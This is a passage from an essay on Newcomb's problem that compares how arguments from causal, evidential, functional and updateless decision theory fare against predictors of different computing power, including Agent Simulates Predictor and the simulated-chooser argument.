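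Kokotajlo notes that Demski, Dai and Scott Garrabrant had already described how this problem arises for updateless agents. Demski writes in *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* that UDT provides no tools for helping several agents coordinate. He thinks that, without some further idea, an updateless agent can't give others a reason to cooperate through its choice of policy, as people had hoped.

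### Is ASP a fair test?

If an agent can pass ASP only by limiting how much she thinks, it is unclear whether failing it counts against a decision theory. No theory does well on every problem, since someone could always devise one that pays only agents who pick their options in alphabetical order. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore judge FDT on fair problems, in which the payoff depends on what the agent decides, not how she decides it. Newcomb's problem is fair because Omega responds only to the choice it foresees.

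Chris Leong argued in an online discussion that Agent Simulates Predictor (ASP) doesn't seem to be a fair problem. A weak Omega can predict only agents whose reasoning is simple enough, so two agents who both take one box can get different amounts. Slepnev agreed that ASP doesn't seem fair in spirit. He had defined three essentially equivalent classes of fair problems for updateless decision theory (UDT), one of which consists of programs with a halting oracle, but had found no such class for ordinary programs.

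Dai took a more practical view and counted a problem as fair if it captures something about the real world. ASP does this because it is a simplified form of bargaining. (Dai also believes he devised the bargaining game that Soares and Fallenstein credit to Slepnev.) He saw no sign that ASP was unsolvable, and thought his unfinished theory, UDT2, handled it better than earlier versions of UDT. Leong suspected that a theory that did well on ASP would do badly elsewhere. Dai replied that an agent could identify the kind of problem she faced and then apply whichever theory suited it.

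Dai's reply works only if the agent can identify the problem quickly. An agent who needs a trillion steps to recognise ASP has already done more computation than a weak Omega can follow. The random case of the LPP shows how a general search can use up all the available time.

Yudkowsky and Soares's definition has a flaw of its own, which Diffractor illustrates with a variant of Newcomb's problem. The agent must pick one of two boxes, a plain one and a shiny one that she values at $10 for its looks. Omega works out which box a follower of one particular theory would take, and puts $1,000 in the other. Everyone who takes the same box gets the same amount, so the problem is fair by the definition. Yet followers of that theory never get the $1,000, while followers of other theories can work out which box holds it and take that one.

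So a payoff that depends only on the act isn't enough for fairness, and Slepnev's remark about running time suggests that it may not be necessary either. How long an agent thinks is something she does and can control, much like which box she takes. In the LPP, these are the only two things about her that affect her payoff, so anyone who counts both as part of her behaviour can call the LPP fair.

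Another participant in Leong's discussion made ASP fair by turning it into a long series of rounds. In each later round, both the agent and Omega have enough computing power to reconstruct all the earlier ones, and Omega is a logical inductor that predicts the agent's next choice. Omega will learn any regular policy from the record, whatever program produces it, so the agent's payoff eventually depends only on her policy.

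### Learning and discounting

Demski and Vanessa Kosoy argued about this kind of series in the comments on Lukas Finnveden's *Formalising decision theory is hard* (2019). Kosoy objects to the usual approach of giving the agent a model of Omega and asking what it should do, because real agents have to learn their models. She argues that any ordinary learning algorithm that faces Newcomb's problem repeatedly ends up taking one box, because that earns more money. It behaves as if taking one box caused the million to appear.

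Demski agreed that learning matters, but asked what would happen if Omega were much slower than the agent. Once the agent was consistently one-boxing, a model in which her choice doesn't affect Omega would fit everything she saw, and under that model two-boxing would earn her $1,000 more. Once she was consistently two-boxing, a model in which she controls Omega would look better, so she might never settle on either choice.

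Kosoy's answer depended on how Omega works. If Omega learns from the agent's past choices, the agent can easily model it, because it is weak, and will discover that Omega fills the box after repeated one-boxing. If Omega looks only at the agent's code and ignores its behavior, the agent will end up taking both boxes. Kosoy doubted that the second case is a fair test. In the extreme case, a weak predictor is a one-line program that always outputs "defect", with a code comment claiming that it does so only because it knows the other player will defect. Demski accepted that an agent needn't care about a predictor that weak.

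He then supposed that the rounds are far apart and that the agent cares much less about later ones. If Omega expects her to repeat her last choice, taking one box costs her $1,000 now and puts $1,000,000 in the next round's box. If a dollar in the next round is worth less than a tenth of a cent to her now, two-boxing is better, and Kosoy thought the agent should do it. If she could visibly bind herself for the next round, she should do that as well.

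Demski didn't think the agent's impatience was the real issue. If both parties can think before the first round and each has the other's program, Omega may be right the first time. A one-boxing agent would then get $1,000,000 immediately, which even the most impatient agent would prefer. So would an agent who expects never to meet another predictor.

Kosoy replied that Omega can't be both much weaker than the agent and reliable in the first round, because the agent could work out Omega's forecast and defy it. Demski pointed out that the agent could do this but has no motive to, so Omega has no reason to expect it. Demski is right if the agent wants only money. Kosoy also asked how the agent could know that Omega would be right the first time. An agent who had learned this from meeting many other predictors would also have learned to take one box.

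By the end, the two were close to agreement. Demski conceded that a sufficiently impatient agent should take both boxes if Omega's first guess is fixed in advance. He proposed that an agent could use the first part of her thinking time to practise on smaller problems of the same kind, and notice that in some of them deciding early gives a better result. If she notices too late, two-boxing is probably the best she can do.

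Kosoy called this "sort of reasonable" and sketched a learning agent who could do it. The agent chooses which programs to run on an attached computer. In each round, Omega tries to simulate her and succeeds unless she has run a program that takes too much computation for it to copy. If it fails, it might assume that she will take both boxes. She can then learn that if she runs no such programs and takes one box, the box is full. This rule guarantees her $1,000,000. She could also learn exactly how Omega's forecast depends on her own internal state, but that rule doesn't specify what her state will be, so it guarantees her only $1,000. She follows the rule with the best guarantee, so she avoids the demanding programs and takes one box.

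## Which arguments for one box or two survive under each assumption?

An agent who avoids demanding calculations so that Omega can follow her has already accepted that she should aim for one box, which two-boxers don't accept. But the arguments on both sides make assumptions about how Omega predicts. Some work only if Omega is much more powerful than the agent, and others only if it is not.

### Dominance and the simulated chooser

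The dominance argument for two-boxing assumes only that Omega has already filled the boxes, so the agent's choice can't affect what is in them. It has no premise about Omega's accuracy or computing power. But if Omega predicts by simulating the agent in full detail, it creates a second chooser, who chooses before Omega fills the boxes. The assumption is false for this simulated chooser, and the agent may be unable to tell whether she is the simulated one.

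Aaronson made this argument in *Dude, it’s like you read my mind*. Neal reached it independently, and mentions in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* that the journal *Mind* had rejected his paper on it twenty years earlier. His recent paper works out the argument in detail. He assumes functionalism, the view that having a mind depends on what a system does, whatever it is made of. On this view, a detailed enough simulation of the agent is conscious, and its thoughts feel the same to it as hers do to her. Aaronson points out that she can't prove she is real by pinching herself, because the simulation pinches itself too.

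If she is real, her choice determines whether she gets the extra $1,000. If she is the simulation, it determines whether Omega puts the million in the real box. The table shows what the real agent receives in each case.

| | You are real; the simulation took one | You are real; the simulation took both | You are the simulation; the real agent will take one | You are the simulation; the real agent will take both |
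|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Gain from taking one | −$1,000 | −$1,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |

Neither choice is better in every column, so CDT has to weigh the columns by their probabilities. If she is equally likely to be real or simulated, and wants the real agent to have the money, one-boxing is better by

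½ × (−$1,000) + ½ × $1,000,000 = $499,500.

This figure doesn't depend on Omega's accuracy. EDT also favours one box. If each chooser has a 99% chance of doing what the other does, one-boxing is worth $995,005 and two-boxing $5,995. The gap is about twice as large as under CDT because EDT also counts her choice as evidence of what the other chooser does.

The odds needn't be even. CDT recommends one box whenever the chance that she is the simulation is greater than 1 in 1,001.

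### Objections to the simulated chooser

One objection is that a simulation might not be conscious, however detailed it is, in which case a conscious agent would know that she is real. Neal thinks she should then treat the simulation like any statistical prediction, and CDT would again recommend both boxes. But she has to be very confident that simulations aren't conscious. If she thinks there is even a 1% chance that they are, and a 50% chance that she is the simulation if so, her chance of being one is about 0.5%, which is five times the chance above which CDT recommends one box.

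Another objection is that the simulated chooser may not care what the real one receives. Omega presumably ends the simulation once it has its answer, so a simulated chooser who cares only about her own future has nothing to gain from either choice. An agent with such preferences should therefore decide as if she were real, and EDT then recommends one box and CDT two, as usual.

Neal finds it bizarre that a simulated chooser would be indifferent to the real agent, because the two have nearly identical thoughts and neither is sure of being the simulation. He also doubts that this indifference is coherent, because people change from minute to minute, and someone who cared only about the exact person she is now would have no reason to care about her own future. If the chooser thinks she is equally likely to be the simulation or the real agent, CDT recommends one box as long as the simulated chooser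 values a dollar for the real agent at more than a tenth of a cent.

But the simulated agent may want the dollars in the simulated boxes, for as long as they last, and taking both boxes gets her more of them. Aaronson rules this out in a reply to a reader of *Dude, it’s like you read my mind* by stipulating that her goal is to maximise what the real "you" earns. This goal isn't part of CDT, so the argument shows only that CDT recommends taking one box to agents who have it.

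The same limitation appears in the prisoner's dilemma with a twin, which Schwarz discusses in *On Functional Decision Theory*. Twinky and her clone each get one year in prison if both stay silent and five if both confess. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other gets ten years. Each cares only about her own sentence. Even if Twinky is unsure which of the two she is, she has no reason to stay silent under CDT, because confessing shortens her sentence whichever she is.

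A powerful predictor may also predict the agent without simulating her, by finding a proof of what she will do or by using two primes to replace her trillion squarings with a short calculation. Aaronson would still count such a predictor as a copy of her, since he defines "you" as anything that suffices to predict your future behaviour. But the short calculation involves no deliberation about which boxes to take, so an agent who is deliberating about that can be sure she isn't the calculation, and the dominance argument applies to her as before.

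Neal thinks only a simulation could predict human agents and nearly always be right. He accepts that one might refuse to call this Newcomb's problem, because the agent can no longer be sure that Omega has filled the boxes. In his view, either Newcomb's problem with a nearly perfect predictor is impossible or the right choice is to take one box.

He sets aside agents that are programs on ordinary digital computers. Omega could copy such an agent exactly and run the copy on a faster machine, but it is unclear whether two identical runs would be two conscious beings or one. If there is only one, the agent can't ask which of the two she is.

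### When the agent can tell that she is real

A matched Omega may be able to simulate only the first N steps of the agent's deliberation, as in the LPP. During those steps, the agent could be the simulation. If she is, taking one box within N steps puts the million in the real box, and deliberating longer leaves it empty. So if she meets the conditions about consciousness and concern, CDT gives her a reason to take one box quickly.

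A follower of CDT who can count her own steps knows after N steps that she is real, because Omega would have stopped a simulation by then. Her argument for one box no longer applies, and CDT now recommends taking both boxes.

In ASP the agent knows from the start that she is real, since Omega is too weak to simulate her. The same is true of anyone who faces a statistical predictor. The simulated-chooser argument does not apply to them, and CDT recommends taking both boxes.

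### How EDT's evidence disappears

EDT recommends one box if the choice is strong enough evidence of what the opaque box contains. Let B be everything the agent knows. One-boxing has the higher expected value if

Pr(full | one box, B) − Pr(full | two boxes, B) > 0.001.

An agent who has computed Omega's forecast assigns the same probability, either 1 or 0, to the million being in the opaque box whether the agent takes one box or two. EDT therefore recommends taking both boxes, however good Omega's record is.

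She can also lose the evidence without computing anything. In a standard example, the smoking lesion, Susan enjoys smoking and believes that it doesn't cause cancer. Smokers get cancer more often only because a lesion causes both cancer and smoking. EDT seems to recommend that she not smoke, since smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion, although abstaining wouldn't remove it. Defenders of EDT reply that the lesion makes people smoke by giving them a desire to, and that Susan can feel the desire. Once she has noticed this "tickle", smoking gives her no further evidence about the lesion, so EDT permits it.

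The same could happen if Omega relies on something the agent can notice, such as her first inclination towards one box or two. She could then tell what Omega probably forecast, and her final choice would add little or no evidence about it.

Neal describes a lesion that causes no tickle. Everyone wants to smoke and knows the facts, and the lesion affects which decision rule people follow. Susan finds out which rule she follows only by deciding, so her choice is still evidence of whether she has the lesion, and under EDT she should abstain. He thinks a statistical predictor works similarly. In his example, Norwegians and Italians settled a town, and their descendants differ in religion, diet, reading and much else. Omega predicts with 80% accuracy from some of these differences, but a participant doesn't know which ones matter or in which direction. The EDT argument for one box therefore survives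 even with this weak predictor. Neal rejects the argument because a participant who knew exactly how these causes connected her choice to the prediction would see that taking both boxes was better.

The philosopher John Pollock argued in a similar way, using a gene that reveals the forecast. Suppose the agent can take a test for the gene after Omega has filled the boxes. Whatever the result, she should then take both boxes. Pollock concluded that she should also take both without the test, and shouldn't pay $500 for it. Arif Ahmed, a philosopher who defends EDT, denies that this follows. Her choice is evidence about the box's contents only before the test, so she faces two different problems and can rationally choose differently in them.

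Ahmed's reply is consistent, but it commits him to saying that the agent should avoid information. Suppose Omega is right 80% of the time and, before choosing, the agent thinks the box is equally likely to be full or empty. Without the test, one-boxing has an expected value of $800,000 under EDT. If she takes the test, she will then take both boxes and receive $501,000 on average. She should therefore refuse the test even if it is free, and pay up to $299,000 to avoid it, assuming that her decision about the test isn't evidence of the forecast. A fast computer that reveals the forecast has the same effect as the test.

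When the agent and Omega are equally powerful, EDT's argument for one-boxing depends on which of them finishes calculating. If Omega has simulated the agent to the end, she hasn't learned the forecast by simulating Omega, and her choice is still evidence of what Omega predicted. Her choice is no longer evidence if Omega ran out of time and she knows its default forecast, or if she has proved, without simulating Omega, what it will do.

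An unfinished calculation may leave the agent nearly sure of the forecast. Suppose she is equally likely to take one box or two and thinks the box is 99.9% likely to be full. The probability that it is full if she takes one box can still exceed the probability that it is full if she takes two by as much as 0.002, so EDT may recommend one box. It can't once she is more than 99.95% sure of the box's contents.

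### How much more Omega has to know

Hoang (2020), in *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox*, calculates the strength of this evidence when Omega and the agent differ only in their data. He divides the agent into Emma, who forms beliefs, and Dan, who makes decisions. Emma can't be certain what Dan will do, because if she gave two-boxing a probability of zero, the expected payoff conditional on two-boxing would be undefined.

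Omega starts from the same prior probabilities as Emma and has all her data, along with some that she lacks. It estimates the probability that Dan will take one box and fills the opaque box with that probability. Emma doesn't know the estimate, but her own uncertainty about it has a mean *p* and a variance σ². Her probability that Dan takes one box is also *p*, because Omega knows everything she knows and she would adopt its estimate if she learned it. Hoang then derives

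Pr(full | one box) = *p* + σ²/*p*

Pr(full | two boxes) = *p* − σ²/(1 − *p*).

The difference is σ²/(*p*(1 − *p*)). The denominator measures Emma's uncertainty about Dan's choice, and the ratio is the share of that uncertainty she expects Omega's extra data to remove. With the usual sums, she prefers one box if this share is at least 0.001.

For example, let *p* be one half. If Emma thinks Omega's estimate is equally likely to be 48% or 52%, the ratio is 0.0016. One-boxing is worth $500,800 and two-boxing is worth $500,200. If the estimate is equally likely to be 1% or 99%, Omega is nearly omniscient about Dan and the ratio is about 0.96. One-boxing is then worth $980,200 and two-boxing is worth $20,800.

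If Omega has the same data as Emma, she knows its estimate, so the variance is zero and she prefers both boxes. If she has more data than Omega, she also knows its estimate. She again prefers both boxes, as long as the coin toss that decides whether Omega fills the box is independent of Dan's choice, given what she knows.

In a different game, an Omega with the same data can still prevent Emma from being confident that Dan will choose well. Hoang imagines *n* opaque boxes, of which Dan must take one. Omega works out the probability Emma assigns to Dan taking each box, and puts the money in the first box whose probability is 1/*n* or less. Emma can work out which box this is, but she has to believe that Dan will probably take another. With ten boxes, she must think there is at least a 90% chance that he will miss the money. If she were confident that he would take the box with the money, Omega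 would have put the money in a different box.

Hoang assumes that Emma and Omega can both do any calculation, so the results cover only differences in data. A real Omega could have the same data as the agent but finish a calculation that she can't. That would probably affect her choice in the same way as extra data, but Hoang leaves the effect of computing limits as an open question.

### Does a statistical forecast depend on the agent's procedure?

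FDT recommends one box if Omega's forecast depends strongly enough on the output of the agent's decision procedure. The forecast does so when Omega simulates her, and when a matched Omega manages to run her program or prove what it does. It also does so in ASP, where a weak Omega reasons about how she decides, even though existing versions of UDT don't take one box there.

Neal's statistical predictor looks only at facts about the agent, such as her height and schooling. If these facts are linked to her choice the way the lesion is linked to smoking in the smoking lesion problem, the forecast would be the same even if her decision procedure had a different output, so functional decision theory (FDT) recommends taking both boxes.

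But the people Omega surveyed believed that they faced a real Newcomb problem, and some of them may have used the agent's procedure. If her procedure outputs "one box", then those people took one box too. Suppose they make up a share *s* of the people surveyed in her category, and Omega fills the box with a probability equal to the category's share of one-boxers. Then the chance that the box is full is higher by *s* if her procedure outputs "one box" than if it outputs "two boxes", so FDT favours one box if *s* is greater than 0.001. If Omega instead predicts that she will do what the majority of her category did, a few such people can change the prediction only when the category is almost evenly split.

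A statistical predictor can therefore meet FDT's condition, but only if enough other people decide the same way the agent does. It is hard to say who counts as deciding the same way, because someone who has never heard of FDT might reason in nearly the same way without running the same procedure.

Schwarz's main technical criticism is that FDT has the agent suppose a mathematical falsehood whenever she considers an output that her procedure doesn't produce. Anything follows from a mathematical falsehood, so under that supposition the box would be both full and empty. He asks in *On Functional Decision Theory* why the agent shouldn't instead suppose that she is the kind of person who takes both boxes, which is at least possible.

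If Omega scans her brain, this supposition leads to the same choice as FDT, since Omega would have found a different brain. If the predictor is statistical, the supposition implies that she should take both boxes instead. The forecast would have been the same if she had been another kind of person, because the people in the survey would still have chosen as they did.

One can defend FDT's supposition on the grounds that a bounded agent doesn't yet know which output is impossible, so she can consider both, much as a mathematician considers what would follow from either answer to an open question. This defence gets weaker as the agent gets more powerful. If she can prove what she will do before she does it, she is no longer ignorant of which output is impossible, which is why some agents that search for proofs need a diagonal step.

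Schwarz also objects to counting other people who follow the same theory. He imagines someone who would be miserable if he had children, and who believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended not having children, his father might not have had him. He would rather be miserable than not exist, so FDT tells him to have children. A reader replied that the story is inconsistent if every father in the line follows FDT with certainty, but Schwarz had assumed only that this was likely.

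In another of Schwarz's examples, an agent can save herself from ruin by paying a blackmailer $1. FDT tells her to refuse, because a blackmailer who could foresee her refusal would probably have left her alone. Schwarz calls this insane, since she is already being blackmailed. The best reply to Schwarz comes from a commenter known as dxu, who answered that she may be only a hypothetical version of the agent, whose response determines whether anyone blackmails the real one. Schwarz replied that he is sure he is real and that nothing he does could make him merely hypothetical.

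The strength of dxu's reply depends on how the prediction works. If the blackmailer or Omega runs a detailed simulation, there may be someone in the agent's position whose response comes first. A statistical predictor involves no such person, and in that case Schwarz's answer seems right.

### If two-boxers are so rational, why aren't they rich?

One-boxers usually leave with a million dollars and two-boxers with a thousand, so one-boxers often ask why the supposedly rational choice makes people poor. The philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper discussed this challenge in the 1970s, and David Lewis answered it in "Why Ain'cha Rich?" (1981). He wrote that two-boxers never had a choice about whether to have a million, because the money wasn't in their boxes when they chose. In his view, they aren't rich because Omega reserved the million for people it expected to be irrational.

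Lewis's reply is most convincing if Omega is a weak predictor. When Omega is 77% accurate in Neal's population, it fills the box for everyone in the small category, where one-boxing is common, and for 13.9% of people in the large category, where one-boxing is rare.

| | One-boxers' average | Two-boxers' average |
|---|---|---|
| Large category | $139,000 | $140,000 |
| Small category | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
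| Everyone | about $770,000 | about $231,000 |

One-boxers are much richer overall because most of them belong to the small category, but nobody gets into that category by taking one box. Within each category, two-boxers are $1,000 richer than one-boxers.

Neal's "impersonal Newcomb problem" removes the difference between categories. Omega fills everyone's box if most people in the population take one box, and nobody's if most take both. Participants know the size of the majority, say 80%, but not which choice it makes. A participant who considers herself typical should think that her own choice has an 80% chance of being the majority's, so EDT still recommends one box. But two-boxers always leave with $1,000 more than one-boxers, so the argument that one-boxers end up richer fails.

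If Omega simulates each agent separately, one-boxers and two-boxers are never both common among people with the same forecast. Lewis can still reply that the two-boxer's million was never there. But that reply no longer settles what an agent should do if she may be the simulation, because her choice may then determine whether the million is there.

Which theory's followers end up richer also depends on how we compare them. Schwarz accepts in *On Functional Decision Theory* that selfish followers of FDT often end up better off on average, partly because other people give them better options. But he would rather compare how much followers of each theory get in a given situation, however it came about, and by that standard he thinks CDT usually does better. His standard suits someone already standing in front of the boxes. An engineer designing an agent for a world of capable predictors has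 reason to compare average outcomes instead. In ASP, for example, she would want an agent that settles on one box early.

Two-boxers object that every one-boxer could have had $1,000 more. Nozick illustrated this with a friend who can see into the opaque box and would advise taking both boxes whatever he saw. Neal replied in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* that this argument loses its force if the agent may be a simulation. In that case the friend may not be there, and if he is there and understands the situation, he will advise taking one box.

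Ahmed tries to turn the challenge against CDT. In his version, the opaque box holds $100 or nothing and the transparent one is empty. After choosing, the agent must also bet on whether Omega was right. If she bets that it was right, she wins $25 or loses $75. If she bets that it was wrong, she wins $75 or loses $25. When Omega is right 80% of the time, she should bet that it was right under both CDT and EDT. Yet switching both her choice and her bet would have earned her $50 more, whatever Omega had predicted. Ahmed concludes that the challenge can't favour CDT, because it applies to followers of both theories. Neal answers that a statistical predictor couldn't run this game, and that with a simulating predictor, an agent following CDT would waver but then make a sensible choice.

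### Are the two camps playing different games?

David Wolpert and Gregory Benford claimed in 2011 that Newcomb's problem is incompletely specified, and that one-boxers and two-boxers have different games in mind. As Neal describes their view, in one game Omega has a fixed chance of being right whichever choice the agent makes, and in the other the prediction and the choice are statistically independent.

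Neal objects that the second game leaves out Omega's skill. If Omega fills the box with probability *f* whatever the agent does, it is right about a share *f* of one-boxers and 1 − *f* of two-boxers, and the average of these two rates is 50%. Two-boxers don't need to assume that the forecast is independent of the choice. They can agree that the two are correlated and still ignore the correlation, because the choice doesn't cause the forecast.

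Neal's answer seems right about what two-boxers believe. But an agent powerful enough to compute the forecast ends up in something like the second game. Once she knows what is in the box, its contents no longer depend on her choice, even statistically. So the two games can describe the same agent at different stages of her calculation.

The table shows how each argument fares as Omega's power changes. The last row concerns only data, and the others mainly concern computing power.

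| Argument | Omega far stronger | Omega and agent matched | Omega weaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominance, for two boxes | Fails if the agent may be a simulation that wants the real agent to have the money; otherwise holds | The same until Omega's time runs out; holds afterwards | Holds |
| Simulated chooser, for one box under CDT | Holds if Omega's simulation is conscious and wants the real agent to have the money | Holds, on the same conditions, until Omega's time runs out | Fails, because Omega can't simulate the agent |
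| EDT's evidence, for one box | Holds | Holds if Omega finishes and the agent hasn't worked out the forecast | Holds against a survey with secret data; fails once the agent computes the forecast |
| FDT's dependence, for one box | Holds if Omega models the agent's procedure | Holds if Omega can run the procedure or prove its output | Holds if Omega reasons about the procedure; against a survey, depends on how many people share it |
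| One-boxers are richer | Lewis's reply is weakest if the agent may be the simulation | Supports choosing one box quickly if Omega assumes two-boxing at its deadline | Supports designing an agent that settles on one box early; against a survey, two-boxers in the same category are richer |
| Hoang's comparison of data | One box | Two boxes | Two boxes, if any remaining chance in filling the box is independent of the choice |
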